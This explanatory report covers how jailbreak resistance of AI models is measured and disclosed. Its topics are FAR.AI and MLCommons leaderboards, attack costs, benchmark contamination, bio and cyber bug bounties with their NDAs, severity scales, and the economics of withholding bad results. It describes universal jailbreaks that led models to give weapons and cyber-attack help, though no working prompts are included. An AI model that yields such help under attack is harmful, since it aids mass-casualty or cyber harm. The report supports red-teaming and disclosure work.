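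These costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real criminal would pay. A skilled attacker could do better than random search, since 77 per cent of the expert's candidates worked on Grok 4.5.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) could give the wrong impression of Grok if read alone. It describes a $58 attack that obtained harmful information in every domain tested. But the technical report counts an attack that works in any one domain, and even the expert's candidates included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber attacks. MLCommons withholds results at this level of detail.

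### What FAR.AI told the developers

FAR.AI's public report omits operational details of the successful jailbreaks. It describes the general types of technique and includes two shortened transcripts without the jailbreaks that produced them. Before publication, FAR.AI sent an unredacted report to leading AI companies so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards, and gave the affected developers full transcripts. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report by stating their name, organisation and intended use.

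Timm and colleagues don't print the companies' replies or say how long the companies had to respond. They tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and FAR.AI announced the results on 29 July, so SpaceXAI could have had the results for at most 16 days before the announcement. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice. Both periods are much shorter than the 45 days CERT/CC allows for software flaws, though neither FAR.AI nor MLCommons published a working attack when the period ended.

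A version of the report dated 5 August repeats the July costs for Grok and Gemini, and FAR.AI does not appear to have revised the four models' scores since. FAR.AI plans to add major new models as developers release them. Those results would show whether a company's next model does better, but not whether the company fixed the old one.

FAR.AI published the scores together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found version of the listed techniques can reliably get it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. Several leading developers already use the required defences, which are publicly described. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not prove a model is secure, but that failing it shows the model's safeguards are behind the state of the art. Governments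 could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Developers can work towards the standard using the public report, because they need to know the types of attack and the available defences more than the exact prompts that beat their models.

### Does a ranking help attackers choose?

A public ranking can direct attackers to the weakest model. FAR.AI's own argument for the leaderboard, that people refused by one model will shop around for another, makes this worry more serious. The leaderboard shows them which model to try and even which domain is cheapest to attack.

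The costs suggest that the ranking saves a well-equipped attacker little money. If someone with FAR.AI's toolkit didn't know which of the four models was weakest, they could divide their spending equally among them. They would then spend at most about $232 on average before finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, four times the $58 needed to attack that model alone. Knowing the ranking would save them no more than $174. Many of the techniques are already public, so attackers could have discovered which models were easier to jailbreak without FAR.AI's help.

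But attackers face obstacles besides money. Someone who tries several models may give up or be noticed by a developer's security staff. A ranking lets them avoid the companies most likely to catch them. This matters most for people without good tools, for whom $58 is a poor guide to the effort required. No published study seems to have measured whether attackers switch models after reading a leaderboard.

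The main argument for naming the weakest model is that customers can avoid it and its developer has a reason to improve it. This argument is stronger for the hosted models FAR.AI tested than for the open-weight models in the MLCommons test, because existing copies of open-weight models will stay unrepaired. An overall score for an open-weight model still helps someone deciding whether to install it. A breakdown by hazard would help that person more, but it would also help anyone looking for a model to misuse, for as long as copies exist.

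### Training on the test

If developers can read the test prompts, they can train a model to refuse those prompts without making it much safer in general. This can also happen by accident, when the prompts end up in a later model's training data. Researchers call both cases contamination. Maple and colleagues cite an assessment called BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no lasting value as tests. They add that developers can tune a model to score well with a public evaluator, which is why MLCommons keeps its evaluator's configuration private.

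MLCommons' general safety benchmark, AILuminate, limits contamination by using two sets of prompts. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden official prompts, balanced so that a model should score about the same on both. If a model fails on 1 per cent of practice prompts but 8 per cent of official ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice set. To protect the hidden set, MLCommons does not tell developers which official prompts their model failed.

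Version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Benchmark has less protection, because its 264 plain requests come from the public practice set. MLCommons keeps the altered versions secret and intends to use hidden requests in later releases. Until then, a developer who trains a model on the public requests could widen its Resilience Gap and make it look less resilient. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90 per cent of the plain requests and 80 per cent under attack, a gap of ten points. After its developer trains it on the practice set, the figures rise to 98 and 82 per cent. The gap is now 16 points, even though the model gives more safe answers in both conditions.

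Testing a hosted model can also leak an unpublished benchmark, because the organisers have to send their prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer may record them. MLCommons left hosted models out of version 1.0 partly for this reason, so the benchmark omits the models most people use. FAR.AI accepted the risk and ran several hundred thousand prompts.

FAR.AI can instead guard against contamination by drawing a new sample of attacks for each round of testing, because its toolkit can combine 67 techniques in more than 100 million ways. Every sample will use the same techniques until FAR.AI adds others, but a developer that learns to resist them in general has made the improvement FAR.AI wants. If a developer learns to recognise only the 1,500 combinations already tested, it will probably do worse on the next sample.

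Replacing the attacks makes scores harder to compare over time. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, regularly ranks models by a security score called CASI, on which higher is better. In a mid-2026 edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model lost between about 11 and 18 points. The most likely cause is a harder test, because a downloaded model does not change by itself. A customer who noticed only the fall might think the models had become less secure. MLCommons' grades are less affected, because a harder test should also raise the reference model's rate of unsafe answers.

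### Checking a score without the prompts

When organisers withhold a benchmark's prompts, as MLCommons did for version 1.0, outsiders can't repeat the test. MLCommons could check earlier researchers' work because they had described their attacks publicly, and in some cases it could not reproduce the success rates they reported. Maple and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to differing definitions of success, newer models and different test settings, among other things.

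MLCommons' approach is controlled review, in which authorised auditors and researchers examine the full evidence under conditions it sets. Maple and colleagues suggest ways to organise this, including confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence and timestamped submissions. For example, an organiser could deposit a dated copy of the prompts with a third party before testing, so a reviewer could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

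How convincing controlled review is depends on how independent the reviewers are. So far it has included an examination of the attack implementations by one of MLCommons' member organisations. The benchmark's contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and two of the eight models tested are Google's. On conflicts of interest, MLCommons cites its directors' legal duties and its use of several companies to write prompts. It also argues that members have little long-term incentive to cheat. These are reasonable precautions, but a report from a reviewer outside the membership would be better evidence. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to a wider group, though it also decides which requests to grant.

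Outsiders depend on the organisers' honesty, as a mistake in version 1.0 shows. After the testing, Maple and colleagues noticed that one attack had used a model from the Qwen 2.5 family to generate its prompts, and that the same model was among the eight under test. This may have made the tested model look weaker than it is. They disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. The public could not have found the overlap because MLCommons keeps the attacks' identities secret.

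The published figures allow some checks. Maple and colleagues compared their evaluator's judgments with human labels on a separate set of answers. The evaluator missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The second rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the evaluator would then have reported at least 37.9 per cent of answers as unsafe, and it reported only 18.65 per cent under attack. The labelled set may have contained more of the answers that are hard to judge, but only someone with access to the records can check. Without that access, readers can't use the measured error rates to work out how far to adjust the published scores.

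On 600 answers that FAR.AI's staff had labelled, FAR.AI's evaluator missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attempts as successes. The counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. However, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous instructions were accurate. A subject expert could check this using the unredacted answers, which the public cannot see.

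### Who can refuse publication

A developer can sometimes keep its model out of MLCommons' results. Version 1.0 follows the AILuminate benchmarking policy, which sets out when a developer must receive notice and when it may decline publication. For the eight open-weight models, developers could decline only if the licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons said the policy balances giving developers notice and a practice test against keeping its coverage broad and up to date.

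Developers have kept models out of MLCommons' general safety benchmark. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems that qualified for inclusion but have no published grade: xAI's Grok-3-Preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama 3.3 modified by NVIDIA. Their developers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results, and the page does not specify which applies to each company. Listing the systems shows readers that they were considered for testing, but it doesn't show that they would have scored badly, since a company may refuse for other reasons, such as disagreement with the method.

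A company can also test its model in private first. The online practice test uses the same evaluator as the official one and about half as many prompts, and its results are not allowed to appear under MLCommons' name. The company can use the results to improve the model, or it can request an official grade only when they suggest it will get a good one.

The right to refuse will matter more when MLCommons adds hosted models, because their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. A ranking that omits companies that object could make the industry look safer than it is. FAR.AI's report describes no right of refusal. FAR.AI gave companies a chance to correct factual errors, then published the scores of all four models.

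### Security companies that rank models

Some of the companies that rank models also sell protection for them, so they may benefit when models appear insecure. F5 Labs' *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* (2025) published that December's rankings alongside a warning that "defenders without automated systems will struggle to keep up". The warning may be true, but F5 sells security products and has an interest in customers believing it. A monthly ranking also gives potential customers a reason to return to F5's website.

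Such an interest doesn't make the scores wrong. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 98.01, a result that offers customers little reason to buy extra protection. Grok 4.5 scored lowest, at 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3. FAR.AI, which doesn't sell security software but does test models for leading AI companies, also found Fable 5 strong and Grok 4.5 weak. When organisations with different interests and different tests agree, the result is more credible.

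Test results don't always agree. GPT-5.5 scored only 65.35 when it entered F5's ranking, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain. FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most of the requests in a dangerous domain, so a model could do well on its test and still fail often on F5's.

GPT-5.4's results vary even more. A recent edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks it fourth best, with a score of 93.21. 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, which use attacks that researchers have validated, rank it riskiest because 492 of 1,385 attempts succeeded. In Cisco's *Proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 models, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time when the attacker sent one message and 24.68 per cent when the attacker could send several. Cisco also found that turning on the reasoning mode of another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the success rate of multi-message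 attacks by almost 45 percentage points.

A security company can therefore produce an alarming ranking without falsifying anything, by choosing the test or settings on which models do worst. Publishing the settings and the counting rule would reveal that choice without helping attackers much, and outside reviewers could examine the prompts in confidence.

The same recent edition of F5's board ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31, more than twice Grok 4.5's score in August. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its safeguards because FAR.AI and F5 had publicly ranked Grok 4.5 so low, or it may have already planned to. The two scores would also be hard to compare if F5 changed its attacks between editions. Running the same secret attacks on both versions would show how much the safeguards had improved, but not why SpaceXAI improved them.

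## What happens when an outsider reports a flaw to a developer?

FAR.AI has contacts at many AI companies and can send its findings straight to them. A researcher without such contacts has to use whatever channel a developer offers, and the terms vary by company and type of flaw. Anthropic, for example, lets someone who reports a fault in its website publish it once the company has agreed to the timing, but someone who reports a jailbreak through its biological bounty needs permission to describe it, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

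*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. When Anthropic began testing a bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

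### Reporting a biological jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for universal jailbreaks that get models to answer questions about biological weapons, but only if they have accepted the researchers in advance. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic reviews applications and sends invitations through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Both developers require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

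She then has to get the model to answer a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, required a single prompt that would get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic shares its questions with participants and gives them free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards.

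The developer grades the result. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to assess how detailed and accurate the answers are, and OpenAI can give smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. If the researcher's prompt produces four full answers and one vague one, her reward depends on how OpenAI judges the vague answer. Neither company mentions an appeal in its public terms.

Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they took part in it. They need its express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", and the public terms give no end date for this restriction. The terms also make no exception for jailbreaks that participants found before joining. Anthropic may use, share and publish anything they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's April terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the NDA. Its July announcement still requires an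 NDA but doesn't describe its scope.

Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats to Anthropic through a form linked from its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) therefore overstate the problem at Anthropic when they say, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or similar weapons. But Anthropic doesn't promise on that page to reply, pay or refrain from legal action.

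### Reporting other jailbreaks

Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. It launched the channel on HackerOne after a reported cyber jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

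Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber channel is more open than the biological one because of outside pressure on Anthropic, not because the risks differ in severity. Another reason may be that defenders who learn of a jailbreak that gets a model to find software flaws can look for the same flaws and patch them, but they have no comparable way to protect people against a pathogen. That would justify keeping dangerous biological answers secret for longer, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say she found a jailbreak after it has stopped working.

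Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also allows fairly open disclosure of ordinary security flaws in the company's websites and applications. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, supports the researcher's right to publish, and says it will never try to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies. However, the researcher has to wait for Anthropic's written notice before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice.

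That policy excludes adversarial testing of models and directs people with jailbreaks to an email address. The May 2026 version of the rules for Anthropic's public bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks but gives a different email address. Someone with a jailbreak of Claude may therefore have to choose among a form, two email addresses and two HackerOne programmes. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a flaw, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

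| Anthropic or OpenAI channel | Who can use it | NDA | Payment | Publishing the finding | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000, less for partial success | April terms put all findings under the NDA | No stated exception to the NDA |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent | No stated exception to the NDA |
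| Anthropic, public form for biological jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | No | After coordinating the timing | Allowed |
| Anthropic, flaws in websites and applications | Anyone who follows the rules | None mentioned | Available through the bug bounty | After Anthropic's written notice | Allowed for similar flaws |

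According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which deal with more traditional problems such as stolen company data or access to another user's account. SpaceXAI's bounty rules direct people who find problems with its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including a redacted answer that gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This doesn't prove that SpaceXAI ignored the problem, but he had no way to find out whether anyone had read his email.

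Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels, and a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country. Both are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it.

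They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a developer might block one class in a day and still need years to make its models resistant in general. But even if repairs are slow, a developer can accept a report now and use it to decide what to work on. Slow repairs are a reason to allow a longer embargo, or to publish less detail when it ends.

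### The case for confidentiality

Biological bounties invite skilled people to produce dangerous information, so developers have good reasons to control what happens to it. Secrecy gives them time to repair the model before criminals can copy the jailbreak. It also protects the details of the safeguards that testers learn about, and the test questions, which would be less useful in the next round if people had practised on them.

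Even a repaired jailbreak may be worth keeping private, because it could work again with small changes or on another company's model that hasn't had the same repair. The answers it produced also remain dangerous after the repair, because somebody could use them without running the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. Under their proposal, NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but a researcher could describe her work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or an agreed period had ended. She could also notify government bodies and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. In the library example, the testers could announce that they had made the assistant give away the endings of four crime novels and that the company took six weeks to respond, without publishing the four requests.

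### What the NDAs prevent

If participants can't describe even a repaired jailbreak, the public learns little about how well the bounties work. A developer could take a week or a year to fix one, and nobody outside the programme would know which. Secrecy also removes a reason to hurry, since the software studies by Arora and colleagues suggest that vendors patch sooner when a flaw becomes public.

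The NDAs also make it harder to warn other companies. Suppose the researcher reports a jailbreak to Anthropic and then finds that it works on OpenAI's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements don't clearly allow her to tell OpenAI. If she also joins OpenAI's bounty, she will have to check two NDAs before she can warn a third company.

Developers can warn each other about a flaw without help from the researcher who reported it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take part in an information-sharing agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, a researcher who has to keep quiet can't tell whether the other companies affected by her jailbreak have been told about it.

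Outside researchers complain that developers grade reports about their own products by rules outsiders can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a more severe finding brings them more money and attention. An independent grader would therefore help both sides.

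Strict NDAs may also drive away good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter was interested in this kind of work but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. A few comments can't show how many skilled researchers stay away, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty pages don't include the number of applicants who decline to sign.

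Both critics have a stake. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for developers including OpenAI, and might get more work if developers had to use independent graders. He also has a commercial reason not to offend the companies he criticises. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and has found universal jailbreaks himself. Their account of the biological bounties is still easy to check, because the restrictions they quote appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Their account of the channels at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI depends more on their own experience.

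### OpenAI's rules for other companies' flaws

OpenAI also finds flaws in other companies' software, and it keeps more freedom to disclose them than it gives participants in its own bug bounty. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports a flaw privately and usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. But it may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or is unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. It may also tell government agencies and emergency response teams such as CERT/CC. OpenAI says it generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties.

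OpenAI's disclosure policy has no fixed deadline. The company explains in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. A vendor that cooperates with OpenAI may therefore get more than the 45 days CERT/CC allows.

Some of the difference between OpenAI's two sets of rules is reasonable. A vendor can normally patch a software flaw, and a description of the flaw is less dangerous than instructions for a biological weapon. Bounty participants also choose to sign the NDA in return for a possible reward. But OpenAI's reasons for bypassing a vendor would apply to a jailbreak too. If a developer doesn't respond to a report of a biological weapons jailbreak, the finder has at least as strong a reason to tell a government agency as OpenAI has when a software company ignores its report.

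### Protecting researchers from legal action

Researchers can get into legal trouble before they report anything, because looking for jailbreaks may break a developer's terms of use. Terms that ban reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter people from looking for flaws, according to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others. They recommend that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Developers would publish rules for researchers and take legal action only if there was evidence that someone had broken them.

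Anthropic already makes a promise of this kind for research on its websites and applications, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. The same policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise covers her. Anthropic could also close her account without breaking the promise, which could end her research without a lawsuit. The promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose model she tested.

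Longpre, Appel and their co-authors also propose a standard report. It would identify the AI system, record when the flaw appeared and how to reproduce it, name the policy the model broke, and include tags to help the developer rank it against other reports. A researcher could then send the same document to several companies. The reporting system should let her stay anonymous while answering questions about the flaw, which is hard to do through an ordinary company email address.

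### Grading severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with levels from 0 for findings that are merely informative to 4 for critical ones. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working on the scale with Anthropic. It has four components:

| Component | What the grader considers |
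|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak |

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to reach a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but never lower. This rule prevents a developer from reducing an awkward result at the end, though the developer can still choose low scores at the start.

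Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A jailbreak's level can therefore fall because rival models have improved, even if nobody has fixed the jailbreak.

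Anthropic used a similar comparison to assess the technique behind the Fable 5 suspension. It found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. It concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any capability unique to its most powerful class of models. The comparison is relevant, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. But Anthropic had a strong interest in a reassuring answer, so an assessment from someone with no product at stake would have been more persuasive.

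A jailbreak can score zero on the discoverability component if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, while one that is already public gets the maximum. This scoring helps a developer decide how urgently to respond. It would be misleading in a comparison of two years' results, because a company could lower its average by keeping more jailbreaks secret, even if its safeguards hadn't improved.

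The scale doesn't cover biological weapons, the subject of both companies' paid bounties. For those, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric clear enough for an outside expert to apply. A researcher who disagreed with her grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish statistics that show how often it does so but don't reveal any jailbreak.

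### Sending one report to everyone affected

FLARE-AI, the reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University staff advised on, makes it easier to report a flaw to several companies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling out forms for a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more. FLARE-AI replaces these with one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the flaw. It suggests recipients based on the answers, and the researcher chooses among them. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess whatever the reason, the site refers the person to the authorities instead of accepting the material.

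An outsider can report a flaw to CERT/CC through its existing platform for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC and a specialist AI team will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The reviewers can also publish a notice about the flaw. This gives the researcher an intermediary that has long experience with embargoes and doesn't sell the model.

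The design draws on *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of 12 reporting systems with feedback from 49 experts. The service was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. It could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a file for the researcher to send herself. Its developers don't appear to have published any figures since then on how many reports people have filed or how many flaws companies have fixed as a result. FLARE-AI can't release a researcher from an NDA. If she found a jailbreak through Anthropic's biological bounty, she would still need Anthropic's consent to report it through FLARE-AI.

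Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further, with an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade the jailbreaks with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, the researcher could publish an account of her work and collect a reward from a fund the developers paid into. The clearing house would publish aggregate figures for each model, including how many jailbreaks were reported, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

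Choosing the length of the embargo would be difficult when companies fix flaws at different speeds. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three companies, which need 15, 30 and 60 days to fix it. With a 45-day embargo, the third company's model would still be vulnerable for 15 days after publication. If the clearing house waits for the slowest company, the others have less reason to hurry next time. The clearing house could reduce the problem by publishing only a general description on day 45 and releasing the prompt later or never.

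The clearing house would also create new risks, including theft or leaks of the jailbreaks it collects. Money from developers might make it reluctant to criticise them, although it would depend less on any one company if they all paid into a shared fund. Its published totals could mislead readers, since a popular model may attract more reports just because more people test it.

The US government has set up a clearing house for ordinary software flaws. An order in the Federal Register (2026) created it in June to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, with AI companies taking part voluntarily. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Under the order, its job is to find and repair software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't give someone who has found a jailbreak a place to report it.

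### How open should a programme be?

In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explore how software disclosure could be adapted to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties could be a useful strategy. They also asked researchers how open such programmes should be and which incentives would suit them.

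Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the NCSC's view that open programmes bring a wider variety of reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The NCSC suggested a hybrid might work best, with anyone able to take part but trusted testers getting extra access. Parsons, an executive at Intigriti, which runs bounties for other companies, adds that many researchers learn their skills in public programmes, so a developer that relies only on invitations does little to increase the supply of testers. A company could open a narrow part of its system to everyone, then invite the best participants to test something more sensitive.

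Anthropic's two biological channels already resemble such a hybrid. Anyone can use the public form, while accepted participants get the test questions, free access to the model and the chance of a reward. But people who use the form have no stated right to a reply, and accepted participants can't describe their findings without permission. Anthropic already offers a reply within three days to people who report a fault in its website. It could offer the same to both groups, along with a date after which they can publish a general account, and still keep the questions and dangerous answers private.

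## Why do unfavourable results go unpublished, and would full test histories fix it?

A developer that tests its own model can usually keep a bad result private without an NDA, because nobody outside the company has to know about the test. Customers often can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a failure or never looked for one. Silence can therefore help a company more than economic theory suggests, since in theory customers should suspect a company that says nothing. When a company does publish a score, customers can't tell how many others it left out.

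### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when a seller can prove how good its product is but doesn't have to. Suppose four companies sell AI models with security scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Buyers know the four scores but not which company has which, and they know that no company can publish a false score. If all four stay silent, buyers value each model at the average, 50. The companies with 80 and 60 do better by publishing. Buyers then value the two remaining models at 30, so the company with 40 publishes too, and buyers can infer that the last company's score is 20.

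Economists call this unravelling. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which summarises this literature, unravelling is complete only if disclosure costs nothing and buyers know that the seller has the information. Publishing a security result often has a cost, because it may help attackers or competitors. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers value a company that publishes at its quality, and publication costs 0.1. A company of quality t is then left with t − 0.1 if it publishes. If every company below t stays silent, buyers value each of them at the group's average, t/2. The two amounts are equal when t is 0.2, so the worst fifth of companies stay silent. Buyers can still tell that any silent company is in that fifth.

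### When silence may mean that nobody tested

Buyers can infer much less from a company's silence if some companies have no result to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His answer was that investors can't be sure a silent manager has a forecast at all. Similarly, a customer who finds no jailbreak results for a model can't be sure that anyone ran the test.

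Dye's reasoning gives a definite threshold below which companies hide their results. Let q be the share of companies that have a result, and let t be the quality below which those companies stay silent. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The silent group then contains two kinds of company. A share 1 − q of all companies have no result, and their average quality is ½. A further share qt are hiding a result, and their average quality is t/2. Buyers can't separate the two, so they value every silent company at the average of the whole group:

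[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A company whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and hiding it, which is how *The Kind of Silence* (2022) states Dye's condition. The average above must therefore equal t. Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

If half of companies have a result, √(1 − q) is about 0.71 and the threshold is 0.71 ÷ 1.71, or 0.41.

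| Share of companies with a result | They stay silent if quality is below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Companies with bad results can stay silent because outsiders may assume they never tested. When half of companies have a result, most silent companies have nothing to publish, so a company with a score of 0.3 gains by being mistaken for one of them. It is harder to believe that a silent company never tested when nearly every company does, so only very bad results stay hidden.

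Disclosing that a test took place, even without its result, would therefore put pressure on silent companies. Buyers would know which companies had a result and could assume the worst of those that withheld it. Disclosure would also help companies that haven't tested. When half of companies have tested, buyers value an untested company at 0.41 because it might be hiding a bad result. If they knew it hadn't tested, they would value it at 0.5.

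Laboratory evidence suggests that many buyers don't draw the right conclusion when a seller stays silent. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one group of participants decided whether to reveal private information to another. The senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. An earlier draft (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that receivers did better when they could see how often senders of each quality disclosed. Buyers of AI models get little feedback, since they may never learn what a developer left out.

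### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer can also mislead customers with a true result, by running a test several times and publishing only the best one. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 20 per cent of the time. The rate measured in a run of 100 attempts will vary by chance, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. If the developer does ten such runs, the lowest rate will on average be about 1.54 standard errors below the true one, or about 14 per cent (20 − 1.54 × 4). A rival whose model has a true rate of 17 per cent, and who publishes the result of a single run, will probably look worse even though its model is more secure.

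This can happen without any intent to deceive. An engineer who sees a 26 per cent run may suspect a fault in the set-up and repeat the run, but is less likely to question a 14 per cent run. Bigger runs reduce the problem. If each run had 10,000 attempts, the best of ten would average about 19.4 per cent. Publishing all ten small runs would work nearly as well, because readers could average them.

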